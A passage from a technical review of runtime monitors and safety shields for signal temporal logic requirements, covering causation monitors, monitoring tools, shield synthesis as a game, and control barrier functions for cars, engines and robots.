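A resetting monitor discards the earlier signal when it detects a violation, then starts again. In the speed example, it detects both violations, from t = 20 to 35 and from t = 40 to 45. Between resets, its bounds still move in only one direction, so it doesn't show the speed falling after t = 10, while the car is within the limit, or the violation easing after t = 30.

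### Causation monitors

Zhang and colleagues propose monitoring whether the current sample contributes to a violation, by collecting the pairs of predicate and time that cause it. In their example, a car must brake within 5 seconds whenever its speed is above 10. The speed passes 10 at t = 20, but the car doesn't start to slow down until t = 30, so the violation becomes certain at t = 25. By t = 30, the causes are the high speed from 20 to 25 and the missing deceleration from 20 to 30. Samples after t = 30 add nothing to the violation.

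The Boolean causation monitor labels each new sample as a cause of violation, a cause of satisfaction or irrelevant. In this example, it reports a violation from t = 25 to t = 30 and then "irrelevant", which marks the end of the episode. The quantitative version reports how far the current sample is from being a cause of violation. For the speed limit, this distance is 10 minus the current speed, so it rises again when the car slows down.

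For nested formulas, the distance also depends on what earlier samples have already settled. Take the car-following trace with the late recovery, 12, 10, 7, 4, 6, 9, 13:

| Latest sample | Gap (m) | Upper bound of the interval | Violation causation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| t = 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| t = 5 | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| t = 6 | 13 | −1 | 3 |

The 9 m gap at t = 5 completes the violation. The 13 m gap at t = 6 comes too late to repair the violation but isn't one of its causes, so the distance reported by the causation monitor becomes positive again. Zhang and colleagues prove that the ordinary upper bound is the lowest distance reported so far, so switching to the causation monitor loses no information. A matching distance for satisfaction gives the lower bound.

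They compared the monitors on simulated models of a fuel controller and an automatic transmission, using ten random input signals for each requirement. The table gives the average monitoring time per run in milliseconds.

| Requirement | Robustness interval | Resetting | Boolean causation | Quantitative causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fuel ratio stays near its reference | 14.6 | 8.8 | 36.9 | 15.1 |
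| fuel ratio never stays off for more than 1.5 s | 26.8 | 20.2 | 50.4 | 27.4 |
| fuel ratio recovers within 2 s | 42.0 | 45.5 | 48.4 | 81.0 |
| engine speed drops within 3 s of high vehicle speed | 16.7 | 24.0 | 96.1 | 31.2 |

A run took about one second in total, so all four monitors needed little computing time in this setting. The quantitative monitor took almost the same time as the interval monitor on two requirements and nearly twice as long on the others. The Boolean monitor's running time is less predictable because it has to collect the causes of each violation. On the transmission model, its time ranged from 17 to 253 milliseconds, which makes it a poor fit for a system with hard timing limits. The quantitative monitor is the better default if an operator has to follow how a violation develops, although Zhang and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

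### Past-time and future-time formulas

Some requirements concern only the past, such as the rule that a car may change lanes only if its indicator has been on for the last three seconds. A monitor can judge these requirements at once, which is why Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, recommend past-time operators for online monitoring. They write O[a,b] for "at some moment between b and a seconds ago" and H[a,b] for "at every moment between b and a seconds ago".

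Their tool can also rewrite a bounded future-time formula into past-time form, a step called pastification. The "if … then" part of φ becomes

O[2,2](d < 5) → O[0,2](d ≥ 10)

In words, if the gap was below 5 m exactly two seconds ago, it has reached 10 m at some point since. At t = 5 in the running example, the gap two seconds ago was 4 m and the largest gap since then is 11 m, so the formula holds with a robustness of 1. This is the original formula's result for t = 3, given at t = 5. Pastification therefore makes evaluation simpler but doesn't give the verdict any earlier. With the outer G included, the rewritten φ gives its result at t = 6, one second later than the robustness interval does.

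Leaving out the outer G and evaluating the rest at every sample also gives each close approach its own result, so an early violation can't hide a later one. The monitor also checks close approaches after t = 4, which φ ignores. For many "always" requirements, this is an easier remedy than a causation monitor if a delay equal to the inner horizon is acceptable.

### Noise and missing samples

All the intervals so far treat the measured gaps as exact. If each reading could be wrong by up to ε, a monitor can replace every measured margin m with [m − ε, m + ε] and keep the rest of the recursion unchanged. With ε = 1.5 metres, which exceeds the running example's tolerance of 1 metre, the interval is [−0.5, 2.5] after t = 5 and stays the same after t = 6. The verdict therefore remains unknown even though the recording is complete, and only a better sensor or a less demanding formula can resolve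 it. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (2026) addresses the same problem for monitors that process streams of data.

Dropped samples can be more dangerous, because many programs fill the gap with the last value. Suppose the 4 m reading at t = 3 is lost and the program repeats the 7 m reading from t = 2. The close approach disappears from the data, so φ holds vacuously and its robustness rises from 1 to 2, making the drive look safer.

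A better method is to give the missing gap the full range from 0 to 50 m. After t = 6 the interval is then [1, 3], so φ holds whatever the missing value was. If the recovery at t = 5 had also reached only 9 m, the interval would contain zero, and the monitor would correctly report an inconclusive result.

If a sensor stops sending data, the monitor may stop too. The library of Thomsen and colleagues produces a verdict for a time step only once every relevant signal has an update. A vehicle therefore needs a separate timeout that raises an alarm when no verdict arrives, since a stopped monitor otherwise looks the same as a drive without violations. The monitor of Deshmukh and colleagues holds each value constant until the next sample, as RTAMT does in continuous time, so both miss violations that occur only between samples.

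### Available tools

The tool largely determines which kind of verdict an engineer can get. The table is based on the comparison that Thomsen and colleagues published in May 2026.

| Tool | Online output | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| RTAMT | robustness, once the horizon has passed | no intervals or early verdicts; no "until" in its continuous-time online monitor |
| Breach | robustness interval from a fixed starting time | recomputes over the whole signal at each step; mainly for testing and offline analysis |
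| MSTLO | delayed or early verdicts, robustness, intervals | bounded time windows only |

RTAMT is a Python library that connects to Simulink and to the Robot Operating System, a widely used robotics framework. According to its documentation, it has an optimised C++ back end for regularly sampled signals. Its installation notes still cover Python 2 and Ubuntu 16.04, so users may want to test the installation on a current system before committing to it. Breach suits simulations with a known end time, and Zhang and colleagues built their causation monitors on it. MSTLO is written in Rust and also works from Python. Its documentation gives the version as 0.1.0, so users should probably expect changes.

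In Thomsen and colleagues' benchmarks, the Python version of MSTLO was 10 to 13 times faster than RTAMT on regularly sampled signals, and about 50 times faster on an "until" formula. MSTLO is their own tool, and they attribute part of the difference to RTAMT's heavier use of Python. RTAMT still took only about 5 microseconds per sample for the formula shaped like φ, which is fast enough for most robots.

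RTAMT also offers a variant of STL that separates a system's inputs from its outputs, which helps detect vacuous satisfaction. Yamaguchi and colleagues use the rule that every request must receive a grant within 5 time units. When no request arrives, ordinary robustness in their example is 1, which looks like a narrow pass. The variant's output robustness is +∞, because no change in the grant signal could break the rule. Using this for car following would require separate input and output signals, such as the lead car's speed and the follower's speed, respectively.

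Some requirements don't fit STL. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, built a prototype that computes robustness online for a more expressive logic, again by rewriting formulas into past-time form. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues describe RTLola in *Stream-Based Monitoring with RTLola*. It uses a language for streams of data instead of a temporal logic. They stress that an embedded monitor must stay within a fixed amount of memory however long it runs.

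There is less evidence about monitors in daily use on vehicles and robots. Yamaguchi and colleagues demonstrate RTAMT in service-robot and avionics scenarios, while Thomsen and colleagues use the simulated incubator as their case study. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (2026) cites older projects that turned STL formulas into monitors on reconfigurable chips and put a runtime monitor on Robonaut2, NASA's humanoid robot. These projects show that monitors can run on real hardware, but not that they were in routine service in 2025 or 2026. A team putting a monitor on a vehicle should expect to make its own measurements of worst-case timing, memory use and behaviour under sensor failure.

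## Building a shield from the formula alone

Wu and colleagues treat the controller and the machine it drives as a black box and build the shield from the formula alone. At every time step, the shield reads the system's inputs and proposed outputs, corrects the outputs if necessary, and passes them on within the same step. Because the construction uses only the formula, an engineer can retrain or replace the controller and keep the shield, but the shield has no information about the physical system beyond what the formula contains.

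### From the formula to a game

The two engine rules from earlier require |μ| < 0.2 in power mode and |μ| < 0.02 when the engine returns to normal mode. The method replaces each inequality or condition with a true/false variable: A for "power mode", B₁ for |μ| < 0.2 and B₂ for |μ| < 0.02. A describes an input, while B₁ and B₂ describe the output. The method also turns time windows into true/false variables, such as "t ≥ τs" and "t ≤ T".

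The rules then take the form of an automaton, a diagram of states and arrows in which the current state records enough of the past to tell whether a rule has been broken. The engine rules need three states: one for power mode, one for an engine that has left power mode correctly, and an unsafe one. Leaving power mode with |μ| ≥ 0.02 leads to the unsafe state. The tool of Wu and colleagues takes this automaton as its input, so someone has to translate the STL formula first. Long time windows make the automaton large, especially at high sampling rates. For the rule "whenever the gap is below 5 m, it reaches 10 m within 2 s", the states have to track the age of the oldest close approach that still needs a recovery, which takes 4 states at one sample per second and 202 at 100 samples per second.

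The next step is a game between two players. At each turn, the opponent chooses the inputs and the system's proposed outputs, which may be wrong, and the shield answers with corrected outputs. The shield wins if the automaton never enters an unsafe state. An algorithm solves the game backwards. It starts with the set of unsafe states and adds every state in which the opponent has a move that the shield cannot answer without entering the set. It repeats this until the set stops growing. The remaining states form the winning region. For each state in it and each opponent move, the shield stores an answer that keeps the game in the region. If several answers work, the shield uses one that changes the fewest true/false values in the proposed outputs.

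Koenighofer and colleagues describe the same backward search for shields that have a model of the environment, where the model limits what the opponent can do. In a game built from the formula alone, the opponent can make a measured gap jump from 50 m to 0 in one step.

### Combinations that no number can satisfy

Converting inequalities into separate true/false variables loses the connection between the inequalities. Suppose the engine leaves power mode with μ = 0.3, so B₁ (|μ| < 0.2) and B₂ (|μ| < 0.02) are both false. An ordinary true/false shield makes B₂ true, because the rule requires it, and leaves B₁ false to keep the change small. Its output must then satisfy both |μ| < 0.02 and |μ| ≥ 0.2, which is impossible.

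Rejecting such an answer at run time and asking for another isn't a reliable fix. Wu and colleagues point out that the next answer may be impossible too, and that nobody can generally say in advance how many attempts the shield will need within one time step. They therefore check the combinations before deployment and add two more automata to the game:

- A feasibility automaton marks corrected outputs that no real numbers can produce, and the shield must never choose them. In the engine example, it has to make both B₁ and B₂ true.
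- A relaxation automaton marks inputs and proposed outputs that can't occur, such as a clock running backwards. The shield has no obligations after such an event, which makes the game easier to win.

Users can add assumptions about the system to the relaxation automaton. If one of them is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds in the situations that the assumption ruled out.

### From true and false back to numbers

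After determining which inequalities must hold, the shield outputs a number that satisfies them. It first fits a line to the signal's recent values and extrapolates to the present. If the result violates any of the inequalities, a linear-programming solver, which optimises a quantity under linear inequalities, finds the permitted value closest to the average of the last few values.

Suppose the last three values of μ were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, and the system now proposes 0.30 in power mode. The line predicts 0.10, which is below 0.2, so the shield outputs 0.10. If the engine has just returned to normal mode, 0.10 is too high, so the solver chooses a value just under 0.02, the closest it can get to 0.06, the average of the last three values.

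Wu and colleagues call this preference for steady values "robustness", but it is unrelated to STL robustness. A correction just under 0.02 is as smooth as the rule allows, but its STL robustness for |μ| < 0.02 is almost zero.

### Speed and simulations

Wu and colleagues built shields for 13 specifications from seven areas: engine control, autonomous driving, adaptive cruise control, drones, a generic controller, blood glucose and a water tank. Synthesis took between 0.08 and 1.15 seconds and produced shields with 6 to 164 states. The specifications were small, with at most 23 states.

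On a desktop processor, a shield took less than 1 microsecond per step when it had nothing to correct. A correction took 164 to 318 microseconds when the prediction was valid. Wu and colleagues list 165 to 432 microseconds for the solver, which runs when the prediction fails. The prediction, meant as a shortcut, was only about 10% faster than the solver on average and was slower for four of the 13 sets. The paper gives 0.5 milliseconds as the upper limit for a correction. If the solver's times exclude the failed prediction, corrections for 11 of the 13 sets exceed that limit, and the slowest takes about 0.7 milliseconds. Either time is short enough for a controller that issues a command every 10 milliseconds.

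They also ran two larger simulations. In the first, an engine model with five rules, the shield kept the output μ within limits that changed with the engine's mode. In the second, a car approached an intersection at 2 m/s while another vehicle crossed. The car was supposed to stop at t = 5 s, but the experimenters injected a sudden acceleration at t = 6 s that would have caused a collision. The shield overrode it and the car waited.

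The printed rule for that stop is G(distance < 4) → G[0,2](|speed| < 0.1). It requires a stop only if the vehicles are less than 4 apart throughout the run. They start further apart, so the formula is vacuously true and would allow the collision. The simulated car did stop, so the automaton given to the tool presumably expressed the intended rule, with the arrow inside an outer G. A reviewer of such a shield should check the automaton as well as the formula.

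### What the shield guarantees

The corrected outputs satisfy the formula whatever the controller does, if the assumptions hold. How useful this is depends on what the outputs are. In the engine simulation, μ describes the mixture the engine is burning. When μ overshoots, the shield replaces it with a smaller number without changing the mixture. Wu and colleagues say the goal is to prevent the flawed design's output from harming other components, not to correct the design. That may suit a component that fails on extreme values, but a diagnostic program that reads the corrected signal would miss the fault.

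The same limit applies to φ. If the gap d is an input, the opponent can set it to 4 m and keep it there. φ contains no output that the shield could change, so no shield exists. If an engineer declares d an output instead, the tool can build a shield, but it would change a late reading of 9 m to 10 m while the cars remained 9 m apart. A useful rule has to constrain something the controller really sets, such as the commanded acceleration a in m/s²:

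G((d < 5) → G[0,1](a ≤ −3))

With each command held for one second, this makes the car brake at 3 m/s² or harder for two seconds. In the earlier motorway example, that was just enough to widen a 4 m gap to 10 m behind a car that kept its speed. If the car ahead also brakes, the follower can obey the rule and still violate φ. The shield guarantees only the braking command, so the engineer has to work out whether that command produces the required gap.

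One of the cruise-control rules has this problem. It requires the lead car's position minus the follower's to exceed a safe distance. Wu and colleagues report signal counts that imply both positions are inputs, so no choice of output can repair a violation. They omit the automata for brevity, so it is unclear how the tool handled this rule.

In the water-tank example, the physics is built into the rules. One rule shuts the inflow above 93 litres, a threshold that Alshiekh and colleagues derived from a model of the tank. The formula includes that number but not the model, so if the valve let water in faster, the tank could overflow even with the shield enforcing the rule without error.

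### Whether a permitted action always exists

A set of rules is realizable if the shield can satisfy it whatever the opponent does. This is stronger than satisfiability, which requires only that some signal meets the rules. Suppose someone adds G(icy → a ≥ −2) to the braking rule because hard braking on ice makes the car skid. The two rules are satisfiable together, since a drive on a dry road meets both. But when the gap is 4 m on an icy road, the braking rule requires the car to brake at 3 m/s² or harder, and the new rule allows at most 2 m/s². The feasibility automaton excludes that combination, so the shield loses the game. Koenighofer and colleagues say the practical answer in such cases is to lower the safety requirements, if possible.

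A shield must also ensure that the agent will still have a permitted action later, because an action permitted now may lead to a situation with none. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as non-blocking if every permitted action leads only to situations that also have a permitted action, and proves that every non-blocking shield is realizable.

The two water-tank rules together fail this test unless someone adds an assumption. When the level is below 4 litres, the inflow must stay between 1 and 2 for three seconds. When the level is above 93 litres, the inflow must stay at 0 for three seconds. The formulas alone don't exclude a jump from 3 to 94 litres within a second, though no real tank does this. After such a jump, both rules would apply at once and require conflicting inflows.

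Whether a shield exists can also depend on which numbers an output can take. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) use a rule with an input x and an output y, both whole numbers. If x < 2, y must be above 1 at the next step, and if x ≥ 2, y must be below x at the current step. If the opponent plays x = 1 and then x = 2, y must be between 1 and 2 at the second step, and no whole number is. If y could be any real number, the shield could always answer 1.5. A realizability check should therefore use the values that the real actuator can produce.

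Their program searches for the opponent's shortest winning strategy, so the engineer can see what to change. In their drone example, one such strategy is wind too strong for any manoeuvre. Another is wind that reverses direction between time steps, which suggests the environment assumptions are too loose. If the opponent's moves are fixed in advance, the program can search 100 steps in about 8 to 14 seconds, plus a few seconds of preparation. If the opponent can react to the shield, the search usually gets no further than 10 steps, and 20 at most. At 100 samples per second, 20 steps cover a fifth of a second, so this method can't explain most failures that involve a two-second deadline.

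*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier construction that takes the number type into account when building the game. It groups the possible inputs by the combinations of predicates that an output can still achieve. The resulting true/false game is winnable exactly when the original rules are realizable. This construction also works for whole numbers and some non-linear inequalities, whereas the method of Wu and colleagues handles only linear inequalities over real numbers. The shield can also return the permitted output closest to the one the controller proposed.

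On the same 13 sets of rules, they report an average of 0.157 milliseconds for computing a real-valued output, against 0.557 for the older method. The older method's figures match the sums of the prediction and solver times that Wu and colleagues published in 2019, so they probably don't come from a new run on the same computer. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of which algorithm is faster.

### Continuous-space shields for moving robots

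In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kim, Corsi and colleagues apply these ideas to learned controllers for robots whose positions and commands are real numbers. They write the rules in a version of LTL with real-valued variables. Before deployment, a program checks that for every observation and every safe history, at least one action satisfies all the rules. If the check fails, the engineer has to change the rules or the assumptions.

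In general, such a check may never finish, because formulas can refer to a variable's previous value, as in "the new position is the old position plus the last step", and these references can form an unlimited chain. Kim and colleagues avoid such references by looking one step ahead. For example, if position plus step lies in region r, then the next position must lie in r. They prove that the check always finishes for rules that an engineer can rewrite this way. The rewrite requires that the current state and action exactly determine the next values.

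A realizable rule can still fail to express the requirement. For a robot on a line that must never go below zero, the paper gives the simplified rule (x < 1) → ¬(a < −1), where x is the position and a is the next step. This rule permits a step of −0.8 from x = 0.5, which takes the robot to −0.3. The rule x + a ≥ 0 expresses the requirement correctly and is also realizable, because a robot at or above zero can always stay where it is.

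Their main test is a simulated robot that measures distances with 23 laser beams and has to reach a target among unknown obstacles. The collision rules forbid a turn if an obstacle is closer than the threshold for that turn, and they limit each forward or backward step to the free distance ahead or behind. These rules account for the robot's size and motion, so they contain more than a formula for the requirement alone would.

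A robot that only has to avoid fixed obstacles can usually do so by standing still. It may then sit in a corner or swing back and forth until time runs out. Kim and colleagues therefore divided positions and actions into grid cells and added a rule against repeating a recent action in the same place. This rule can forbid every remaining action. With a memory of 100 past actions and an action grid of 3 cells, the shield found no permitted action in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 cells, it always found one in 500 episodes, but the realizability check showed that some situations had no permitted action. Their later experiments used settings that had passed the check.

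The table shows results for five controllers, averaged over five sets of 100 runs. "Closest action" means the shield also tried to keep its correction near the controller's proposed turn.

| Controller | Collisions, no shield | Success, no shield | Success, collision rules | Success, collision and loop rules | Success, both and closest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 3% | 87% | 87% | 90% | 92% |
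| Expert B | 3% | 88% | 87% | 90% | 90% |
| Moderate A | 1% | 77% | 76% | 79% | 80% |
| Moderate B | 4% | 85% | 85% | 87% | 87% |
| Expert A without laser readings | 78% | 22% | 40% | 47% | 69% |

With the collision rules alone, no controller had a collision. The blind controller benefited most, because the shield still received the laser readings. The trained controllers' success rates changed by only a few percentage points, often close to the variation between the five sets of runs.

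Once the loop rule was added, the blind controller collided in about 1% of runs. Kim and colleagues attribute this to obstacles that the sensors missed and suggest adding more beams. The beams are about 15 degrees apart, so a narrow obstacle can fit between two of them. The proof covers only the distances that the robot measures, so it does not cover an obstacle that no beam hits.

In another simulation, four agents had to cross a shared space while keeping a minimum distance from each other. Without a shield, 35–49% of runs included a collision. With the shield, none did, and the success rate rose from 53–66% to 93–97%. The unshielded agents had never learned to avoid each other, so this comparison overstates how much the shield would help a controller trained to avoid collisions. The agents could also observe the whole space, so they had no blind spots like those in the navigation task.

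Kim and colleagues list the time needed to compute a safe action as an open problem. Their program looks for the closest permitted action but accepts any permitted action if it reaches its time limit. The realizability check can also be too strict, because it rejects rules that fail only in situations the shielded robot could never reach. Unlike the navigation robot, a car at motorway speed can't choose to stand still, and it may need several seconds to correct an unsafe gap.

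## Building a shield from the formula and a model of motion

If a car needs several seconds to correct a gap, its shield must predict where each command will lead. Baird and Coogan do this by searching for a complete safe plan at every time step. Control barrier functions reduce this search to one inequality on the current command. Trajectory repair edits a path that driving software has already planned, in one case without a model of the car.

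### Optimising at every step

Baird and Coogan start with an equation x[t+1] = f(x[t], u[t]), which gives the next state of the system from its current state x and command u. They want a formula ψ, with a horizon of h steps, to hold at every time step. At step t, the nominal controller proposes a command û[t], and the shield looks for a plan of N commands u[t], …, u[t+N−1] that solves this problem:

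minimise |û[t] − u[t]|, subject to

- x[τ+1] = f(x[τ], u[τ]) at every step, with every command inside the actuator's limits;
- ρ(ψ, τ) ≥ 0 for every τ from t − h to t + N − b;
- x[τ] ∈ S for the last b steps of the plan.

The shield applies the first command of the plan and solves the problem again at the next step.

The second constraint also covers the past because earlier events can leave obligations unmet. In the running example, a shield that evaluated the recovery rule only from t = 4 onwards would not enforce the recovery that the 4 m gap at t = 3 still requires.

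The third constraint deals with what happens after the plan ends. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary queue and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m to stop. A shield that only checks for a collision within the next second will let the car keep its speed when the queue is 35 m away, because the car will still be 15 m short of it a second later. But at 35 m a crash is already unavoidable, even though every plan so far has passed the check.

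Baird and Coogan prevent this by making the plan end in a persistently safe set S. Once the last b states lie in S, a known control strategy can satisfy ψ forever. For the car, S could contain every state with enough room to stop. The shield would then start to intervene about 60 m from the queue, since one more second at full speed covers 20 m and stopping takes another 40 m. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) uses the same idea for a robot. Once the robot has stopped, a command to stay stopped extends the plan indefinitely.

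The designer has to compute S before deployment. One method starts with a region in which ψ holds as long as the system never leaves it. It then works backwards, as in solving the game in the previous section, and removes every state from which no permitted command keeps the system inside. For instance, if y must stay between 0.9 and 1.1 and each step lasts half a second, the method removes a state with y = 1.05 and a speed of 0.5, because y will be 1.3 at the next step whatever the command is.

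By the main theorem, if the system starts in a state from which safety is possible, the problem has a solution at every later step and ψ always holds, whatever the nominal controller proposes. The proof shows that removing the first command from the previous plan and adding one from the strategy for S at the end gives another valid plan.

### A worked example

Baird and Coogan test the shield on a double integrator, a system whose command sets its acceleration. The command must lie between −1 and 1, and ψ is the recovery rule from earlier: y may leave the band from 0.9 to 1.1 for up to two seconds if it then stays inside for two seconds. A careless nominal controller always commands 1. With one-second steps, the constraints lead to these commands:

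| t (s) | y | Speed | Nominal command | Shield's command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At t = 1, the shield brakes as hard as it can even though y is still in bounds. The speed of 1 will carry y to 2.1 at the next step, and with any gentler braking y could not return to bounds by t = 4. At t = 4, y is back in bounds but has to stay there until t = 6, so the shield doesn't allow any acceleration yet. From t = 5 the cycle repeats.

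The shield accepted the full nominal command at t = 0 and had to reverse it completely one second later, because the optimisation problem minimises only the change to the current command. A small change now can therefore lead to a much larger one later. A passenger might prefer a shield that spread the correction over the whole plan.

The theorem's condition on the starting state matters too. With steps of 0.25 s, Baird and Coogan start the system at rest at y = 0, and it can just reach y = 1 and stop there within two seconds. From y = −1 it could move at most 1.75 in that time, to 0.75, which is below the band, so no shield could enforce ψ.

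### Solve times and limits

On a laptop from 2022, each problem took 9.9 ms to solve with one-second steps and 43 ms with 0.25-second steps. When Baird and Coogan added the clause about past excursions above 1.3, the times rose to 11 ms and 49 ms. The four-second horizon covers 4 of the one-second steps or 16 of the shorter ones. At 100 steps a second, it would cover 400, and the solver would have only 10 ms for each problem.

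The problem is hard because an "or" or an "eventually" can be satisfied in more than one way. Mixed-integer convex optimisation represents these choices with variables that can only be 0 or 1, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. Baird and Coogan say that this limits the approach to short horizons and relatively simple formulas. In practice, the approach also requires a linear model of motion and convex predicates, although the theorem covers nonlinear systems. The printed definition of robustness swaps the maximum and the minimum for "always" and "eventually", so anyone implementing the method will need the definition from another source.

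The guarantee depends on an exact model. If a gust of wind pushes the system off its predicted path, the next problem may have no solution, and the published algorithm has no step for that case. Baird and Coogan leave bounded uncertainty to future work. For car following, the model would also have to predict what the driver ahead will do.

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a filter that replaces the search for a plan with a function Q. For each command, Q gives the best robustness the system can still achieve afterwards. The filter accepts the nominal command if its Q is at least zero, and otherwise applies the command with the highest Q. It therefore still outputs a command when every command leads to a violation. The drawback is that its corrections are more abrupt, because it switches to the best command instead of the acceptable command nearest to the nominal one.

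Both designs check only whether the formula can still hold. A controller that tries to maximise robustness has a further problem, because past states can limit the robustness it can still achieve. In the running example, the 7 m gap at t = 2 caps the robustness of φ at 2, so recovering to 12 m and recovering to 20 m get the same score. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) defines a "robustness-to-go" that depends only on the future trajectory and on what remains of the formula. In the paper's simulations, a controller that planned with this measure performed better than one that used ordinary robustness.

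### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function b(x, t) is a function of state and time whose staying non-negative keeps the system in a required set. Lindemann and Dimarogonas, in *Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2019), design such functions from STL formulas. They consider systems whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, and the command u must satisfy

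(∂b/∂x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u) + ∂b/∂t ≥ −α(b(x, t)).

The left side is the rate at which b changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases from there, so b may fall quickly while it is large but can't fall further once it reaches zero. If b starts at zero or above, it therefore never becomes negative.

The deadline enters through the way b changes over time. In one of their examples, a robot at the origin must come within 5 of the point (10, 0) at some moment between t = 5 and t = 15. The barrier function is

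b(x, t) = 10 − t/3 − (distance from x to (10, 0)).

At t = 0 the robot is 10 away, so b = 0. The permitted distance then shrinks steadily and reaches 5 at t = 15, so a robot that keeps b non-negative meets the deadline. For an "always" formula, the permitted region must lie inside the required region throughout the time window.

The same construction works for the recovery in the running example. At t = 3 the gap is 4 m and has to reach 10 m by t = 5, so a straight-line schedule gives b(d, t) = d − 4 − 3(t − 3). On the recorded signal, b is 0 at t = 3, −1 at t = 4 and 1 at t = 5. The recovery meets its deadline but is a metre behind schedule at t = 4, so a shield with this barrier would have intervened even though the drive satisfied φ. The optimisation-based shield would not have intervened if, under its model, the gap could still grow by 4 m in the remaining second.

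### Combining barriers

For formulas joined by "and", Lindemann and Dimarogonas combine the barriers b₁, b₂, … with the smooth minimum described earlier, using β = 1. If the result is non-negative, so is every barrier.

However, adding barriers makes the combined function more restrictive than the formula. Suppose a robot must come within 10 of the origin by t = 15 and be near the point (100, 100) from t = 55 to t = 60. If the first barrier stayed active, the robot would have to be in two distant places at once. The method therefore drops each barrier when its operator's time window ends.

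At each moment, a quadratic program finds the command u that satisfies the barrier inequality with the least effort uᵀQu, where Q is a matrix of weights. This program is a controller but not yet a shield, because it does not include a nominal command. The designer can turn it into a shield by minimising the distance to the nominal command instead of the effort. *STL-GCS* (2026) does this for a robot that follows a planned path, with obstacle avoidance as an additional constraint.

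The quadratic program has only as many unknowns as there are commands, so it is much easier to solve than a search over a whole plan. Lindemann and Dimarogonas simulated five robots carrying out 90 seconds of meetings, visits and handovers. A solution took 5 milliseconds on average on a two-core 1.8 GHz processor, and the robots satisfied the formula. However, a repulsion term in the motion equations, rather than the formula, was meant to keep the robots apart, so the proof doesn't cover collisions between them.

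### Where barrier functions fail

Lindemann and Dimarogonas's proof assumes that the commands have no limits and can move the state in any direction. A car meets neither condition, because its brakes have a maximum force and its pedals set the acceleration. The command therefore doesn't appear in the rate of change of the gap, so the inequality for b(d, t) above can't constrain it directly. The barrier would have to include the speeds of the two cars as well.

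Two requirements can also call for motion in opposite directions. Lindemann and Dimarogonas give the example of a robot that must stay at least 15 away from (50, 50) and get within 10 of (90, 90) between t = 5 and t = 15. If the robot approaches along the diagonal, avoiding the obstacle calls for moving straight back, while reaching the target calls for moving straight ahead. At t = 1.2 the two effects cancel at a point near (38, 38), where the slope of b is zero. No command changes b there, so the quadratic program may have no solution. The robot could drive around the obstacle, but a method that uses only the local slope can't find that route.

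The formulas are limited too. "Always", "eventually" and "until" can contain predicates joined by "and", but no "or" and no other temporal operator. φ breaks these limits because it has an "if … then" and an F inside a G. An engineer could work around this by starting a new recovery barrier each time the gap falls below 5 m, but then the code that starts it would also need to be correct.

Later work relaxes some of these limits. Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2022) extend the approach to formulas containing "or" in *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions*. *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) covers more of the language by using spatiotemporal tubes, which are regions that move and change shape over time. *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (2026) allows for limits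 on the control commands, but only for "always" formulas whose window starts at the present moment. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat formulas that require reaching one region by a deadline while avoiding another in *Safety-Critical Control Under Timed Reach–Avoid Specifications*. They construct the safe sets during operation by predicting what a backup controller would do.

### Barriers throughout training

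Yüksel and colleagues use barrier functions to enforce visits to chargers and moving targets while an agent is still learning. Their sequential version measures spare time. The shield first puts the tasks in an order that the agent can complete, and then computes for the i-th task

bᵢ = (time left for task i) − (worst-case distance along the route to task i) / (u_max − d_max).

Here u_max is the agent's top speed and d_max is the largest disturbance. The route runs from the agent to the first target and then from target to target. The worst-case distance assumes that every target moves away at its top speed until its deadline. The "time left" for a task also accounts for later tasks, since a visit that meets its own deadline can still make the next one impossible.

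For example, take an agent that moves up to 1 m per step, with a disturbance of up to 0.1 m per step. A charger is 30 m away and can move 0.2 m per step, and the agent has 60 steps left to reach it. The worst-case distance is 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 42 m. The disturbance can reduce the agent's top speed to 0.9 m per step, so the trip may take 46.7 steps, which leaves 13.3 to spare. The agent can explore almost freely until this reserve runs low.

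The shield uses the smallest of the bᵢ as its barrier b. The learning agent proposes a command u_RL, and a quadratic program computes a correction u:

minimise ‖u‖² + Kε, subject to

- (rate of change of b under the command u + u_RL) + α(b) ≥ −ε,
- ‖u + u_RL‖ ≤ u_max.

The slack variable ε ≥ 0 relaxes the first inequality when the speed limit makes it impossible to meet, so the program always has a solution. A large weight K keeps ε at zero whenever possible.

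The slack variable permits the late arrivals that kept the satisfaction rates during training at 99.56% and 95.2%. The lower rate is for a task that combines three requirements:

F[0,60] G[0,10](at target 1) ∧ F[150,180] G[0,10](at target 2) ∧ G[0,190] F[0,110](at charger)

The two targets can drift far apart, leaving little time to travel between them, and arriving even one step late violates the formula.

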